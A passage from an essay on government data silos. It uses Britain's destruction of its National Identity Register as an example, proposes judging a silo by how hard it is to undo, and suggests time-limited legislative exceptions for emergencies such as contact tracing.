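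Britain went further and destroyed a whole register. A new government abolished identity cards in 2010, and in February 2011 officials wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes from the National Identity Register, which held the details of about 15,000 early cardholders. To restore the register, a later government would have had to pass a law and collect everyone's data again, in public. If ministers had only locked the database, an official could have reopened it quickly.

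A useful test of any silo is how hard it would be to undo. If a minister controls the key, joining the files takes one order and a few hours of computing. If separate elected governments hold the records, with no shared identifier and no standing permission to search, the minister needs legislation, money and the consent of people who can refuse.

A silo that is hard to undo is also hard to open for legitimate purposes, such as tracing contacts in an epidemic. A legislature can allow for such cases by letting the key holders permit a specific link for, say, 90 days, after which it closes unless the legislature votes to extend it. The files produced by the link would have to be deleted when it closes, or a merged database would remain after the emergency.
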